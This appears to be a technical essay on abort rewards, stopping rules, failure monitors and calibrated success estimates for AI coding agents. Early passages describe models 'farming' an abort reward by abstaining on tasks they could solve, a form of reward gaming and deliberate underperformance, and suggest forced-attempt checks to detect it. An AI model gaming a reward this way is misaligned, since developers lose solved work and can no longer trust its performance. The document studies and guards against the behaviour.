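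A model that aborts very often isn't always farming the abort reward, since aborting may earn it less than attempting the tasks would. Agarwal and colleagues trained a coding model with a reward of 1 for a correct program, 0 for a wrong one and 0.1 for abstaining. It ended up abstaining on 97.5% of the validation tasks, for an average reward of about 0.11. Another version of the same model solved about 42% of such tasks when they forced it to attempt them all, which would have earned an average reward of about 0.42. So the abort reward wasn't too high, and the collapse points to a failure of training.

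The forced attempts can also reveal farming. Agarwal and colleagues trained that second version alongside an auditor, and it abstained more selectively. When they blocked its abstentions, it failed on 86% of the tasks it would have abandoned, compared with 58% of all tasks. A developer can run the same check by forcing the agent to attempt a sample of the repairs it tried to abort. On the evenly spread queue with an abort reward of 0.3, the agent should solve about 15% of them. If it solves 40%, it is either farming the reward or badly underestimating its chances of success.

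Rewarding only proper aborts can encourage unnecessary ones. When Chen and colleagues selected a harness only for how well it handled blocked tasks, the agent wrongly abandoned 4.4% of feasible terminal tasks, compared with 0.7% when they also selected for solving feasible tasks. In the customer-service experiment, selecting for abstention alone cut the number of new feasible tasks solved from 19 of 32 to 9, although each figure comes from a single run per task.

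*TIAR* discourages farming by tying the reward for abstaining to how often the model's attempts at a question succeed. The reward rises when attempts fail, becomes negative when most succeed, and reaches −1 when they all do. If the model answers a question correctly nine times in ten, an attempt is worth 0.8 on average, on a scale from −1 to +1. Abstaining would earn 0 under a fixed reward but −0.8 under this one, which doubles the loss from farming. If the model abstains every time, there is no success rate from which to calculate the penalty, so the developer would need to force a few attempts to find out whether the question was solvable.

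## When to abort during a run, and what compute costs change

The thresholds so far apply when compute is ignored and the agent can abort only before it starts. In a real run, every step uses compute, and the agent can abort after any step. Penalizing compute use raises the threshold for a single decision at the start. Being able to stop later lowers it, because the agent can try a doubtful task and abort before using much compute if the early signs are bad.

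### The price of an attempt

Write c for the compute an attempt uses, in reward units. If a solved task is worth $100 and an attempt uses $5 of compute, c is 0.05. An attempt then earns p − c on average, so it beats an abort when

p > r + c.

With an abort reward of 0.3, the threshold rises from 0.30 to 0.35, and the agent aborts another 50 tasks on the evenly spread queue of 1,000. It would have solved about 16 of them. Aborting them earns 15 and saves 2.5 in compute, so the agent does slightly better by aborting them.

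Failed attempts usually use more compute than successful ones. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* that failing coding agents tend to run longer and repeat themselves. If the compute cost is 0.05 for a success and 0.15 for a failure, the general formula gives a threshold of (0.3 + 0.15) / (0.95 + 0.15), or about 0.41.

Compute may be too cheap to matter on short repairs. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of 425 runs by GPT-5.6 Luna on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, at $28.44, or about 7 cents a run. If a solved task is worth $100, that would move the threshold by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Compute cost becomes important when runs are much longer or compute is scarce.

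### Compute already spent

Suppose an agent has used 0.2 of compute on a repair and now has a 40% chance of finishing it with another 0.05. If it carries on, its average total is 0.4 − 0.05 − 0.2 = 0.15. If it aborts for a reward of 0.3, its total is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. The 0.2 lowers both totals equally, so the agent only has to compare 0.35 with 0.3, and it should carry on. It should not quit because it has already used too much compute, or persist in a hopeless run to justify the compute it has used.

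Past spending can still affect the decision indirectly. A long run without a working patch suggests that the task is hard and the agent is less likely to succeed. The run's length also makes the next step more expensive. *EET* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) explains that coding agents typically feed the whole conversation back into the model at each step, so the cost of a run grows faster than its length.

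### Carrying on with the option to quit

During a run, the agent should compare the abort reward with its continuation value. This is the expected reward from carrying on, net of further compute, assuming the agent makes the best choices from then on, including whether to abort later. Backward induction calculates this value by working from the last decision back to the first.

Suppose a repair allows two rounds of work, and the compute for each round lowers the reward by 0.05. The first round solves the task with probability 0.2. If it fails, the agent notices and also learns its chance of success in the second round, which is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.1. The second round ends with a submission the agent can't check beforehand, so a failure there earns 0. The abort reward is 0.4.

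An agent that has to commit to both rounds at the start expects the second to succeed 30% of the time. The attempt is worth

0.2 − 0.05 + 0.8 × (0.3 − 0.05) = 0.35,

so the agent aborts. Its overall solve probability is 0.44, which is above the abort reward, but the attempt uses 0.09 of compute on average and that raises the threshold to 0.49.

Now let the agent abort between rounds. If the second round has a 0.5 chance, continuing is worth 0.45 and the agent continues. If the chance is 0.1, continuing is worth only 0.05 and the agent takes the 0.4. A failed first round therefore leaves it with 0.425 on average, and starting the task is worth

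0.2 − 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.425 = 0.49.

This is more than 0.4, so the agent should start.

| Abort reward | Value if the agent commits to both rounds | Value if it may abort between rounds | Best plan when it may abort between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.41 | Start, and abort if the second round has a 0.1 chance |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.49 | Start, and abort if the second round has a 0.1 chance |
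| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.63 | Start, and abort if the first round fails |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.79 | Abort at once |

Starting is worthwhile at any abort reward below 0.75 if the agent can quit partway, but only below 0.35 if it can't. A developer who estimates solve probabilities from complete runs and screens out every task whose probability is below the abort reward will therefore reject some tasks that are worth starting.

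### Pandora's box

The 0.75 is a reservation value, a concept from the economist Martin Weitzman's 1979 solution to a problem called Pandora's box. A searcher faces several closed boxes. Each has an opening cost and contains a prize drawn from a known distribution, and the searcher can stop at any point and keep the best prize found. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, define a box's reservation value, which they call its fair-cap value, as the number τ that satisfies

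average of max(0, prize − τ) = opening cost.

A searcher who already holds a prize worth τ gains nothing on average by opening the box. In Weitzman's optimal strategy, the searcher opens the boxes in order of reservation value, highest first, and stops once the best prize so far exceeds the reservation value of every closed box.

The abort reward works like a box that is already open, with r inside. A round of work that costs c and succeeds with probability p has a reservation value of 1 − c/p, which is 0.75 for the first round in the example. The agent should try the round if this is above r, or equivalently if

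p > c / (1 − r).

With r = 0.4 and c = 0.05, the Pandora formula gives a threshold of 0.083, while r + c gives 0.45. The Pandora threshold is lower because it applies when the agent notices a failed attempt and can still abort for the reward, whereas r + c applies when a failed attempt forfeits that reward.

Coding agents are usually somewhere in between, since they can run some tests themselves but can't see the hidden ones that decide the reward. If the agent catches a share v of its failures before submitting, the threshold is

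(r × (1 − v) + c) / (1 − v × r).

An agent that catches half its failures would have a threshold of 0.31 in this example. Better self-testing therefore makes harder tasks worth attempting at the same abort reward.

Weitzman's boxes are independent, but a coding agent learns something about the second round of a repair from the first. The simple ordering rule therefore isn't guaranteed to be best for most coding tasks, and the agent needs backward induction or a learned estimate of its continuation value. The rule fits repeated sampling better. Kalayci and colleagues had language models generate answers until the best score from a separate reward model passed an estimated reservation value. This matched the quality of generating a fixed number of answers and picking the best, with 15% to 35% fewer generations.

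### A stopping rule at every token

Davidov and colleagues apply this kind of decision to every token, the small pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time. The model can end the run for the fixed reward r by producing an abstention token, and it does so as soon as the value function V falls below r. V is the expected final reward if the model keeps writing and never abstains. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, V is the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the text so far.

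This V leaves out the option to abstain later, so it can be lower than the continuation value. Including that option makes the calculation circular, because the value of continuing depends on when the model will abstain, which depends on the value of continuing. Davidov and colleagues avoid this by calculating V for the original model, which has no abstention token.

Assuming that the model knows V exactly, they prove that the rule:

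- earns at least as much as never abstaining, and strictly more if the model can reach a point where V is below r
- earns at least as much as applying the same threshold once, before the model writes anything
- earns at least as much as applying it once at a later token, provided that a run whose V has fallen below r can't climb back above r by then
- is the best possible policy with an abstention token, provided that the original model is already the best possible policy without one.

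The first three results hold even if the reward includes the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model, but the last requires that penalty to be zero.

The proof of the last result depends on V staying constant while an optimal model writes. When answers are either right or wrong, such a model answers correctly whenever a correct answer exists, so V is 1 or 0 from the first token and the model abstains immediately or never. The theorem is therefore of little use for an agent that discovers halfway through a repair that its approach is failing.

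Davidov and colleagues also bound how much reward the rule can add. The model abstains as soon as V crosses r, so abstaining partway through a run gains at most the largest drop in V from one step to the next. If V falls gradually, the reward gain is tiny, and the main benefit is the compute saved, which their reward doesn't include. Coding agents may gain more, because a single test result can sharply lower the chance of success.

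To estimate V, they train a probe, a small neural network that reads the language model's internal activations. They train it on finished answers and give every position in an answer the same label, correct or incorrect. The probe adds about 10,000 parameters to models with billions.

They tested the token-by-token rule with Phi-3 and a version of Qwen2.5 on olympiad mathematics problems and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. Qwen solved 43% of the olympiad problems without abstaining. With the rule set to abstain on 90% of them, it solved 91% of the problems it answered, compared with 75% for the best rule that checked at one fixed token and 69% for the best rule that decided from the question alone. For Phi-3 at the same abstention rate, the token-by-token rule reached 64%, while the two alternatives reached 33% and 34%. On GSM8K, both models scored 87% or 88% without abstaining,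 and the token-by-token rule raised this to 92% at a 10% abstention rate and 99% at 90%.

The probe's scores ranked runs well but weren't accurate probabilities. Davidov and colleagues therefore chose cutoffs to hit a target abstention rate, and the actual rates on new problems were within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average. A developer who sets the cutoff from the value of a fallback needs accurate probabilities, because a score of 0.4 can be compared with an abort reward of 0.4 only if it means a 40% chance of success.

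### Waiting costs nothing until compute has a price

Davidov and colleagues present early abstention as a way to save compute, but their reward doesn't penalize compute use, which weakens the theoretical case for stopping early. Without such a penalty, waiting can never lower the agent's expected reward as long as the abort action stays available. An agent that is about to abort can continue and decide just before it submits. It can then submit for a higher expected reward if the attempt has recovered, or abort for the same reward as before if the attempt still looks bad.

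Aborting early can lose reward in the two-round repair. If compute is free and the abort reward is raised to 0.5, the rule aborts at the start, where V is 0.44, and earns 0.5. An agent that completes one round first earns a reward of 1 in 20% of cases and can abort for 0.5 in the rest, for an average of 0.6.

The theorem about later checkpoints corrects for this loss with a term the paper calls the "expected recovery surplus". For each run that the rule ended before the later check, the term counts the amount by which V would have exceeded r at that check, or 0 if V would have been below r. The surplus is the average over all runs, with runs that the rule didn't end counting as 0. In the example, V would have reached 1 in 20% of runs, so the surplus is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which is the difference between 0.6 and 0.5.

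In the paper, the surplus is an exception that disappears if bad runs can't recover. The surplus also means that, with free compute, no early abort can beat a well-informed check at the end. The baselines in the experiments decided before the answer or at a fixed token partway through, so the results don't measure how much reward the rule lost by not waiting until the end.

Once compute has a price, the surplus shows how long to wait. If V is below r, one more step is worth its cost c when

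average of max(0, V after the step − r) > c,

with V now net of any later compute. This is Weitzman's equation again, with the abort reward in place of τ. The first round in the example has a surplus of 0.1, so it is worth paying for at a cost of 0.05 but not at 0.15. (A step that fails this test may still be worthwhile if it leads to a more informative one.)

### What monitors save and what they destroy

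Most systems for ending agent runs early use an outside monitor instead of an abort action that the agent chooses. They show how early in a run failure becomes predictable and how many good runs a stopping rule ends by mistake, but not how an agent responds to an abort reward.

*StopLoss* fine-tunes small language models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, to predict whether a repair run will fail. Each training example covers up to three recent actions and their results from a completed run, and is labeled by whether that run eventually passed. The resulting monitor checks a live run at its fifth tool call and every third call after that, and ends the run if the predicted risk of failure exceeds a cutoff. Liang and colleagues chose the cutoff to stop at most about 5% of successful runs in a calibration set, then replayed recorded runs on new tasks to see what the monitor would have done.

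The monitor in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* is smaller still, at 0.6 billion parameters. It reads the bug report and the last eight steps. Its training labels include both the final result and the share of target tests that each intermediate patch passed. With a target of stopping 5% of successful runs, it saved between 14.6% and 20.4% of tokens across four models. For Qwen3.6-27B, the model that produced its training runs, it saved 20.4%, while a rule based only on the number of steps saved 11.4%.

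The table gives results on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The StopLoss figures for money saved and runs stopped follow from the rates that Liang and colleagues report, and the savings are net of the monitor's cost. The Fail-Fast savings are in tokens.

| Monitor, agent and tasks | Compute saved | Successful runs stopped | Share of stopped runs that would have succeeded |
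|---|---|---|---|
| StopLoss, GPT-5.6 Luna, Verified | 5% | 1% | 33% (3 of 9) |
| StopLoss, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Pro | 36% | 8% | 30% (9 of 30) |
| StopLoss, GPT-5.6 Luna, Pro | 45% | 28% | 57% (40 of 70) |
| Fail-Fast, Qwen3.6-27B, Verified, 5% target | 20% | 5% | 24% |
| Fail-Fast, Qwen3.6-27B, Verified, 25% target | 49% | 24% | 41% |

The last column is the abort reward at which the stops break even, before counting the compute they save. If 24% of the stopped runs would have succeeded, each stop loses 0.24 of a solved task on average, so the fallback has to be worth at least that much. For GPT-5.6 Luna on SWE-bench Pro, the fallback would have to be worth at least 0.57.

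Liang and colleagues judge their monitor by the cost per solved task, which fell by 24% in that setting. But the number of solved tasks also fell, from 144 to 104. Their measure improves whenever the share of agent spending avoided is greater than the monitor's relative cost plus the share of successes lost. It does not include the value of a solved task. On SWE-bench Verified, the monitor saved about $1.50 and lost three solved tasks, which is a bad trade if a solved task is worth more than about 50 cents and nobody takes over the aborted tasks. With a fallback worth 0.35, the nine aborts earn 3.15, slightly more than the three successes they replace. At these prices, the case for stopping depends almost entirely on the fallback. Nine runs are too few to settle whether this monitor pays for itself.

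A monitor can also cost more than it saves. Judging the same excerpts with GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model, cost $33.20, while the runs themselves cost $28.44 in total.

The cutoff that lost 1% of successes on SWE-bench Verified lost 28% on SWE-bench Pro. Successful runs on Pro were longer and so had to pass more checks, which Liang and colleagues suggest is one cause. If two checks each pass 98% of successful runs, together they pass 98% when both reject the same runs, but only 96% when they reject different ones. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) designed the monitor in *Doomed from the Start* to limit this combined loss. It checks each of an agent's first six rounds, and a search over the six cutoffs finds the combination that saves the most compute while keeping a chosen share of all successful runs.

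Their monitor reads the model's activations, which gave a useful signal in the first round, when observable behaviour predicted failure barely better than chance. With a target of keeping 90% of successful runs, it saved up to 60.2% of tokens in a text-based crafting game and 54.9% on a simulated shopping site. At 95%, the savings were 45.0% and 41.5%. The tests used small models on short tasks that didn't involve code, so the percentages may not carry over to repairs. The number of runs needed for a guarantee should carry over, because the guarantee depends only on sample size. To certify with 95% confidence that a monitor keeps 99% of successful runs, a developer needs at least 299 successful runs, even if the monitor never stops one of them.

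### Asking the agent whether to stop

An agent can also monitor itself. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs by five models in four settings: a box-pushing puzzle, question answering with search, warehouse management and SWE-bench repairs. They then replayed each run to the model that produced it. At every turn, the model had to estimate how much more budget it needed or declare the task impossible.

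Stopping each run the first time the model declared success impossible would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 Instant saved the most, but it also wrongly declared success impossible most often. The savings were largest on the warehouse and repair tasks and close to zero on search questions, where runs ended too soon for early stopping to help. The replay figures exclude the tokens that a live agent would use to make the estimates.

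The models were slow to recognize failing runs. When runs that eventually failed had used 60% of their budget, the models still judged more than 70% of them feasible, consistent with their general overconfidence. A compute penalty can't correct this by itself, because an agent that overestimates its chances also overestimates its continuation value.

*EET* decides when to stop an agent by giving it a summary of a similar past repair and asking it to rate its confidence in its patch. The agent stops refining the patch if its confidence is high. If confidence is low after a complete patch, an agent that normally generates several patches stops making more. The method cut costs by 19% to 55% across six combinations of agent and model, and no combination's success rate fell by more than 0.2 percentage points.

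These savings are only partly relevant to an abort action, because some come from finishing good patches sooner, and an agent that gives up still submits the patches it has. The confidence ratings are more informative. Patches rated below 40 passed only 9% to 14% of the time, so even a modest abort reward would have been better than submitting most of them. In one test, when the agent kept the early stops but lost the summaries of past repairs, costs fell by 59% instead of 28%, but it solved 10.4 percentage points fewer tasks.

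### A second attempt as the fallback

Wang and colleagues give a stopped task back to the same model rather than to an engineer. The model starts the new run with a clean conversation and can inspect, apply or ignore the code changes from the stopped run.

Qwen3.6-27B's overall success rate rose from 66.6% to 71.8% with the looser monitor, which stopped about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded. This used 43.8% more tokens than a single run per task. The reported recovery rates imply that second attempts solved about 55% of the stopped tasks, compared with 41% if the original runs had continued. The abort was therefore worth about 0.55 minus a penalty for the compute used by another attempt.

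Restarting without the old code changes solved about 42% of the stopped tasks, about as many as letting the first run finish, and used 18.2% more tokens overall. A fresh attempt by the same model was therefore a poor fallback in this experiment unless it could reuse earlier work. Keeping that work took extra compute, partly because the agent had to finish its current edits before stopping. Stopping immediately saved some compute but left half-finished code and lost more of the runs that would have succeeded.

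### Charging for compute or capping it

A developer can limit compute by penalizing it in the reward or by capping the number of steps or tokens. A cap is simple and bounds the worst case, but it doesn't penalize compute used below the limit, so an agent that maximizes its reward has no reason to abort a hopeless task early. The ImpasseBench runs that used their full budget on broken environments also had no compute penalty.

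A tight cap also stops promising runs. Guo and colleagues tested a turn limit based on the length of earlier runs, with one extension for agents that reached it. The limit cut costs by 41.4% on average, more than *EET* did, but the success rate fell by 10.7 percentage points. In the two-round example with an abort reward of 0.4, a cap of one round lowers the task's value only from 0.49 to 0.47, but it cuts the chance of solving the task from 40% to 20%.

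Subtracting a penalty for each step gives the agent a reason to stop sooner when its prospects are poor and to continue when they are good. The penalty has to apply to failed and aborted runs as well as successful ones. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) instead multiplies the reward for success by a factor below 1 for each exploratory action, and a failed run gets a reward of 0 however long it takes.

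Their tasks have no abort action, and adding one with a fixed reward would make the decision to abort depend on steps already taken, which it shouldn't. Suppose the reward for success starts at 1 and each step multiplies it by 0.95. After ten steps, a solved task earns 0.60, so with an abort reward of 0.3, the agent needs a 50% chance of success to submit instead of aborting. Before the first step, 30% would have been enough. Applying the same discount to the abort reward keeps the threshold at 30%.

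Penalizing compute use in the reward doesn't guarantee that the agent learns to use compute well. In one of Ding and colleagues' tasks, the agent writes code that reads a data file in an unknown format. It can run a small test of the format, which reduces its reward, or run its code and risk an error that is more informative but reduces the reward more. Reinforcement learning on the discounted reward alone did not teach the agent to adapt its testing to how predictable the format was. Giving it explicit probabilities for the possible formats helped, both with and without further training. The equivalent for an abort action would be to give the agent an estimate of its chance of success and tell it how much the next step would reduce its reward.

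A penalty on each action can also discourage useful checks. If running tests carries the same penalty as any other action, an agent may skip them and miss failures it could have caught before submitting. Basing the penalty on the compute each action uses may help, since a short test run often uses much less than another long stretch of model reasoning.

When a whole queue shares a fixed compute budget, the right charge per attempt can be far above the compute bill, because each attempt takes the place of another. Suppose the abort reward r is 0.3 and there is enough compute for only 400 attempts on the evenly spread queue. The agent should make the 400 most promising attempts, which means a threshold of 0.6. The threshold is r + c, so the charge c should be 0.3, even if the electricity costs almost nothing. If the team buys enough compute for 600 attempts, the charge falls to 0.1 and the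 abort reward stays at 0.3.

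## What wrong success estimates do to the threshold

An agent that consistently overestimates its chances of success attempts tasks it should abort. A developer can correct this by raising the abort reward, but no change to the reward can fix estimates that fail to separate the tasks the agent will solve from the ones it won't.

### Where an overconfident agent really stops

Suppose the agent estimates a task's solve probability p as g(p), where g rises with p. The agent aborts when g(p) < r, so its real threshold is the value of p at which g(p) = r.

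Suppose the fallback is worth 0.5, the developer sets the abort reward to 0.5, and the agent's estimate is the square root of p. The agent then estimates 90% for tasks it solves 81% of the time, a mild error, but it also estimates 50% for tasks it solves only 25% of the time, so its real threshold is 0.25. The table shows the effect on the evenly spread queue of 1,000 tasks, with each abort worth 0.5.

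| Agent | Real threshold | Aborted | Solved | Failed | System value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts everything | 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Accurate estimates, price of 0.5 | 0.50 | 500 | 375 | 125 | 625 |
| Overconfident, price of 0.5 | 0.25 | 250 | 469 | 281 | 594 |
| Overconfident, price of 0.71 | 0.50 | 500 | 375 | 125 | 625 |
| Accurate estimates, price of 0.71 | 0.71 | 707 | 250 | 43 | 604 |

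The overconfident agent attempts 250 tasks with p between 0.25 and 0.5. These attempts earn an average of 0.125 points less than aborting would, so the agent loses 31 points in total, or 0.031 per task. That is a quarter of the 125 points that the abort action could have added.

An abort reward of 0.71 corrects the threshold because the square root of 0.5 is 0.71. This works only while the error persists. If a model update makes the estimates accurate, the agent starts to abort every task with p below 0.71, as in the last row.

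Training can have the same effect if the developer also sets the abort reward to 0.71 during training. Reinforcement learning strengthens whichever action received more reward, regardless of the agent's estimate. On a task with p = 0.6, an abort would receive 0.71 and an attempt would receive 0.6 on average, so training favours the abort and moves the real threshold towards 0.71. The developer should therefore adjust only the abort value that the agent compares with its estimate, and keep the training reward for aborts at 0.5.

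A wrong success estimate changes an agent's decision only when it falls on the other side of the threshold from the true success rate. If the threshold is below 80%, an agent that states 99% for tasks it solves 80% of the time makes the same choice on them as an accurate agent would. Expected calibration error (ECE), the usual measure of miscalibration, groups tasks by stated estimate and averages the gap between estimate and success rate over all the groups, including those where the gap changes no decision. Two agents with the same ECE can therefore lose very different amounts at the same abort reward.

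### Estimates that can't rank tasks

An agent like Agent B in the earlier example is perfectly calibrated but gives every task in the queue the same 50% estimate. It attempts every task if the abort reward is below 0.5 and aborts every task if the reward is above 0.5. With a fallback worth 0.5, both policies earn 500 points, so the abort action adds nothing.

Estimates that vary at random are no better, because the agent then aborts a random sample of tasks. Each abort earns r instead of the reward from an average attempt, so the developer does best to have the agent attempt every task if the average solve probability is above r and abort every task if it is below.

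### What coding agents estimate

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, collected success estimates from three models on 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro. One copy of each model attempted the repair, and another estimated the chance that the repair would succeed. Before the run, the second copy could read the issue and the code but couldn't execute anything. During the run it saw the steps so far, and afterwards it saw the finished patch. In one version of the final check, it was told to search for bugs before giving an estimate.

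| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the run | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the run | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the run | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the run | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

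With an abort reward of 0.5, an agent that acted on Gemini's pre-run success estimates would attempt nearly every task and fail 78% of them.

The ranking was also weak. The AUROC figures are imprecise because each model solved only 22 to 35 tasks (the 95% interval for GPT's 0.62 runs from 0.50 to 0.75). Even if 0.62 is accurate, it gives the agent little basis for choosing which tasks to abort. Suppose GPT's estimates only divided the tasks into a better half and a worse half. With 35% solved overall and an AUROC of 0.62, the agent would solve about 46% of the better half and 24% of the worse half. It should then attempt every task if the fallback is worth less than 0.24, and abort every task if the fallback is worth more than 0.46.

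Showing the model the finished patch tended to make its ranking worse, though the differences were not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch leads the model to give too little weight to how hard the task is. For one repair to a web browser, the model estimated a 45% chance of success before the run, because the agent might get the exact name of a setting wrong. The estimate rose to 82% after the model was shown a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

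A second opinion from another model would have helped little. Before the run, all three models predicted the same result, pass or fail, on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Between the 25% and 75% points of the runs, the average estimate fell from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude. But it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. With an abort reward of 0.3, an agent with Claude's estimates would typically start a repair, get more than halfway through it and then abort, whether or not the repair was going well. That wastes more compute than aborting at the start and solves fewer tasks than carrying on.

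These models are about a year old, but the problem doesn't seem specific to them. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three ways of prompting agents for their confidence, and all three gave estimates above the observed success rates. The ranking of the estimates was more useful there than in the SWE-bench Pro experiment.

Reading confidence from a model's token probabilities instead of asking the model for a number doesn't reliably help. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) tested 17 measures of this and related kinds on programs written by four small open models. The best measure for each model and benchmark had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.70, and no single measure was best for every model and benchmark. On BigCodeBench, a set of tasks that involve many software libraries, CodeLlama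 was slightly more confident in its wrong programs than in its right ones. It solved 6.5% of the tasks overall but none of the 10% it was most confident about. An abort rule based on that confidence would have kept the wrong tasks, and raising the threshold would have made the selection worse.

The models had 7 and 8 billion parameters and wrote single programs without running them, so the result may not hold for agents that test their work. It still shows that a developer should check the ranking before setting any abort reward.

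### Hard tasks and failing runs

Some estimates are informative about tasks but not about individual runs. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that attempted two repairs to Django, a web framework, ten times each. It solved one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 across the 20 runs, although its predictions depend only on the task. Within either task its AUROC is 0.5, because all ten runs get the same score.

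Studies of failure monitors usually pool runs from many tasks, so their AUROC mostly measures how well the monitor identifies hard tasks. On 80,036 recorded coding runs, a predictor given only each model's failure rate on each task had a pooled AUROC of 0.945. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared only runs by the same model on the same task, monitors given the first few steps had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.55.

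Probes of the model's internal activations did no better, averaging about 0.51 within a task. The first-round signal that Ruan and colleagues found in activations may therefore have partly reflected task difficulty.

To decide whether to abort at the start of a task, the agent needs to know how difficult the task is, because p depends on the task and nothing has happened yet. If the task was worth starting, the agent should abort partway through only when something in the run has lowered its chances of success. In replays of recorded runs under a fixed token budget, a monitor that stopped failing runs increased the number of solved tasks only when its within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Stopping a run gained nothing except the saved tokens, so a valuable fallback would probably lower that requirement.

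Failures became easier to recognize later in a run but were harder to recognize in stronger agents. Within-task AUROC rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten on one set of coding runs by older Llama models. Across 17 models on another benchmark, it was 0.83 for the weakest model but only 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. The models differed in other ways too, but the trend gives little reason to expect that it will be easier to identify failing runs early enough to abort them as agents improve.

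### Recalibrating the estimates

A developer can correct the scale of the estimates without changing the agent. This takes a record of past estimates and results, a curve fitted from one to the other, and an outside rule that compares the corrected estimate with r. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

corrected estimate = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × estimate + b)).

Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing step function of any shape, so it is more flexible but needs more data. For the overconfident agent above, the right correction is to square the estimate, which isotonic regression would approximate with enough tasks. Correcting the estimate fixes the threshold for every abort reward, whereas setting the reward to 0.71 fixes only one threshold.

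As long as a is positive, Platt scaling keeps the tasks in the same order. Isotonic regression can create ties but can't move one task past another. If an agent's estimates don't separate the tasks it will solve from those it will fail, neither method can fix that.

Kaddour and colleagues' results for GPT show that success estimates can be well calibrated and still barely separate successes from failures. Platt scaling cut the ECE of the estimates GPT made after the run from 0.42 to 0.01. Since their AUROC was only 0.58, most of the corrected estimates must lie fairly close to the overall success rate of 35%. An agent that used them would attempt almost every task at an abort reward of 0.1 and abort almost every task at 0.7.

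Rathnasuriya and Yang measured the same limit with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimate and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). For CodeLlama on BigCodeBench, Platt scaling lowered the score from 0.856 to 0.061, but always stating the model's 6.5% success rate would also score 0.061. Across all the models and measures in the experiment, recalibrated confidence scored at most about 4% lower than always stating the success rate.

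A fitted curve also goes out of date when the model changes. On one benchmark in the same experiments, the original DeepSeek-Coder tended to be more confident in its failing programs than in its passing ones (AUROC 0.44). After instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, the AUROC was 0.57. A curve fitted to the original model would have lowered the success estimate as confidence rose, when the tuned model's estimate should have gone up.

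### Better evidence about the task

To improve the ranking, a developer needs new information about the tasks or a different way of examining them, such as Kaddour and colleagues' bug-finding prompt. One failed patch to the library catalogue OpenLibrary added a search field in a single line. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The reviewer told to find bugs noticed that a later function would drop the field from the output, and gave the patch 25%.

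The prompt reduced ECE by 0.12 to 0.13 across the three models. For GPT, it lowered the estimates by about the same amount on good and bad patches, so recalibration would have corrected them better and for less money. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell more on bad patches than on good ones (18 points versus 5 for Gemini, 16 versus 8 for Claude). This suggests better discrimination, although neither difference was statistically significant. The search cost $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review. That is cheap if a solved task is worth $100, but the method needs a finished patch, so it can inform only the decision to submit.

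An outside predictor can help earlier. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from educational testing, in which the chance of success depends on the difference between the agent's ability and the task's difficulty. It estimates the difficulty of new tasks from the issue, the code, the tests and the reference solution. Its predictions had an AUROC of 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.763 on SWE-bench Pro.

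These figures look far better than the agents' own estimates, but they pool results from many agents. Predicting each agent's average success rate for every task already scored 0.718 and 0.656, because some agents are much stronger than others. Knowing that average doesn't help a single agent decide which tasks to abort. A new repair also has no reference solution, but in a comparison where a language model rated the tasks, the scores fell only slightly without one, to 0.833 and 0.748. On SWE-bench Pro, a predictor trained only on other benchmarks scored at most 0.696, so a developer would probably need results from the agent's own queue.

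Better prediction doesn't guarantee better results, because the developer also has to choose how to act on the predictions. In *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?*, Grotov and Malykh (2026) had a small model read the agent's output and measure how surprising each token was, then used this to predict whether the agent's next action would run without an error. These predictions had an AUROC of 0.77 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 0.57 for the agent's stated confidence. When the predicted chance of running without an error was low, a gate blocked the action and made the agent plan again.

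The gate cut the share of actions that produced errors from 21% to 15% and reduced token use by 14%, but the share of tasks solved fell from 49% to 44%. If a solved task is worth $100 and an attempt costs $5 in compute, the gate saves 70 cents of compute per task but loses $5 in value from solved tasks. Some of the blocked actions would have worked, and making a new plan didn't always lead to a solution. The agent can also learn what to fix from a failed action, so the chance of an immediate error is a poor measure of the chance that the task will fail.

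### How a random price rewards honest estimates

A developer can also train the agent to estimate its chance of success more accurately, which requires a reward for accuracy. The abort reward provides one if the agent has to state its estimate before it knows how large the abort reward is.

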